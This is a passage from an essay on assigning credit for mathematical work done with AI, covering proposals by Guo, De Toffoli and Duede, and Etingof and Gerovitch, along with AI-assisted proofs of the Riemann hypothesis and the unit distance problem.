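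In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would assess the human contribution to a paper by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, or responsibility for the result. For the Riemann proof, the focus would be on Alpöge's choice of ideas and setting. But less remains whenever the tools improve, so the same work would get less credit a year later. The rule may be useful for hiring, which depends on what a person can add today, but it is a poor way to write history.

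The third kind of credit is for explanation. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must give people understanding. By that standard, 17 million lines of uncommented code could establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true without yet being a proof in the full sense. One could object that this standard depends too much on the audience, since the same code would become a proof once enough people understood it. The Lean and Mathlib communities also already call such code a proof. The disagreement is partly about what the word "proof" means, but both sides can accept that certainty and understanding are separate achievements, and that different people or systems may deserve credit for them.

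For the unit distance problem, people supplied much of the understanding. Alon and colleagues simplified the argument to a complete proof of only a few pages. Their version raises the exponent above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, far less than Sawin's 0.014, but this is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the argument is much easier to follow. Sawin also explained why the obvious approach fails. Bloom asks of any AI proof whether it has taught mathematicians something about the problem. For the AI's unit distance proof, his answer is a qualified yes, because it showed how much number theory bears on geometry but provided no powerful new geometric tools.

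Some mathematicians want their profession to value this work more. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose moving from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records towards understanding, judgment and communication. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. Hexagon, a new website for mathematical papers, already requires contributors to disclose how much of the text they understand and how much of it an AI wrote.

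Work on explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and recognising its sources has only begun. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still reduces the central inequality to 13 assumptions that it does not prove outright. The guide also lists the published results on which the Lean code relies.
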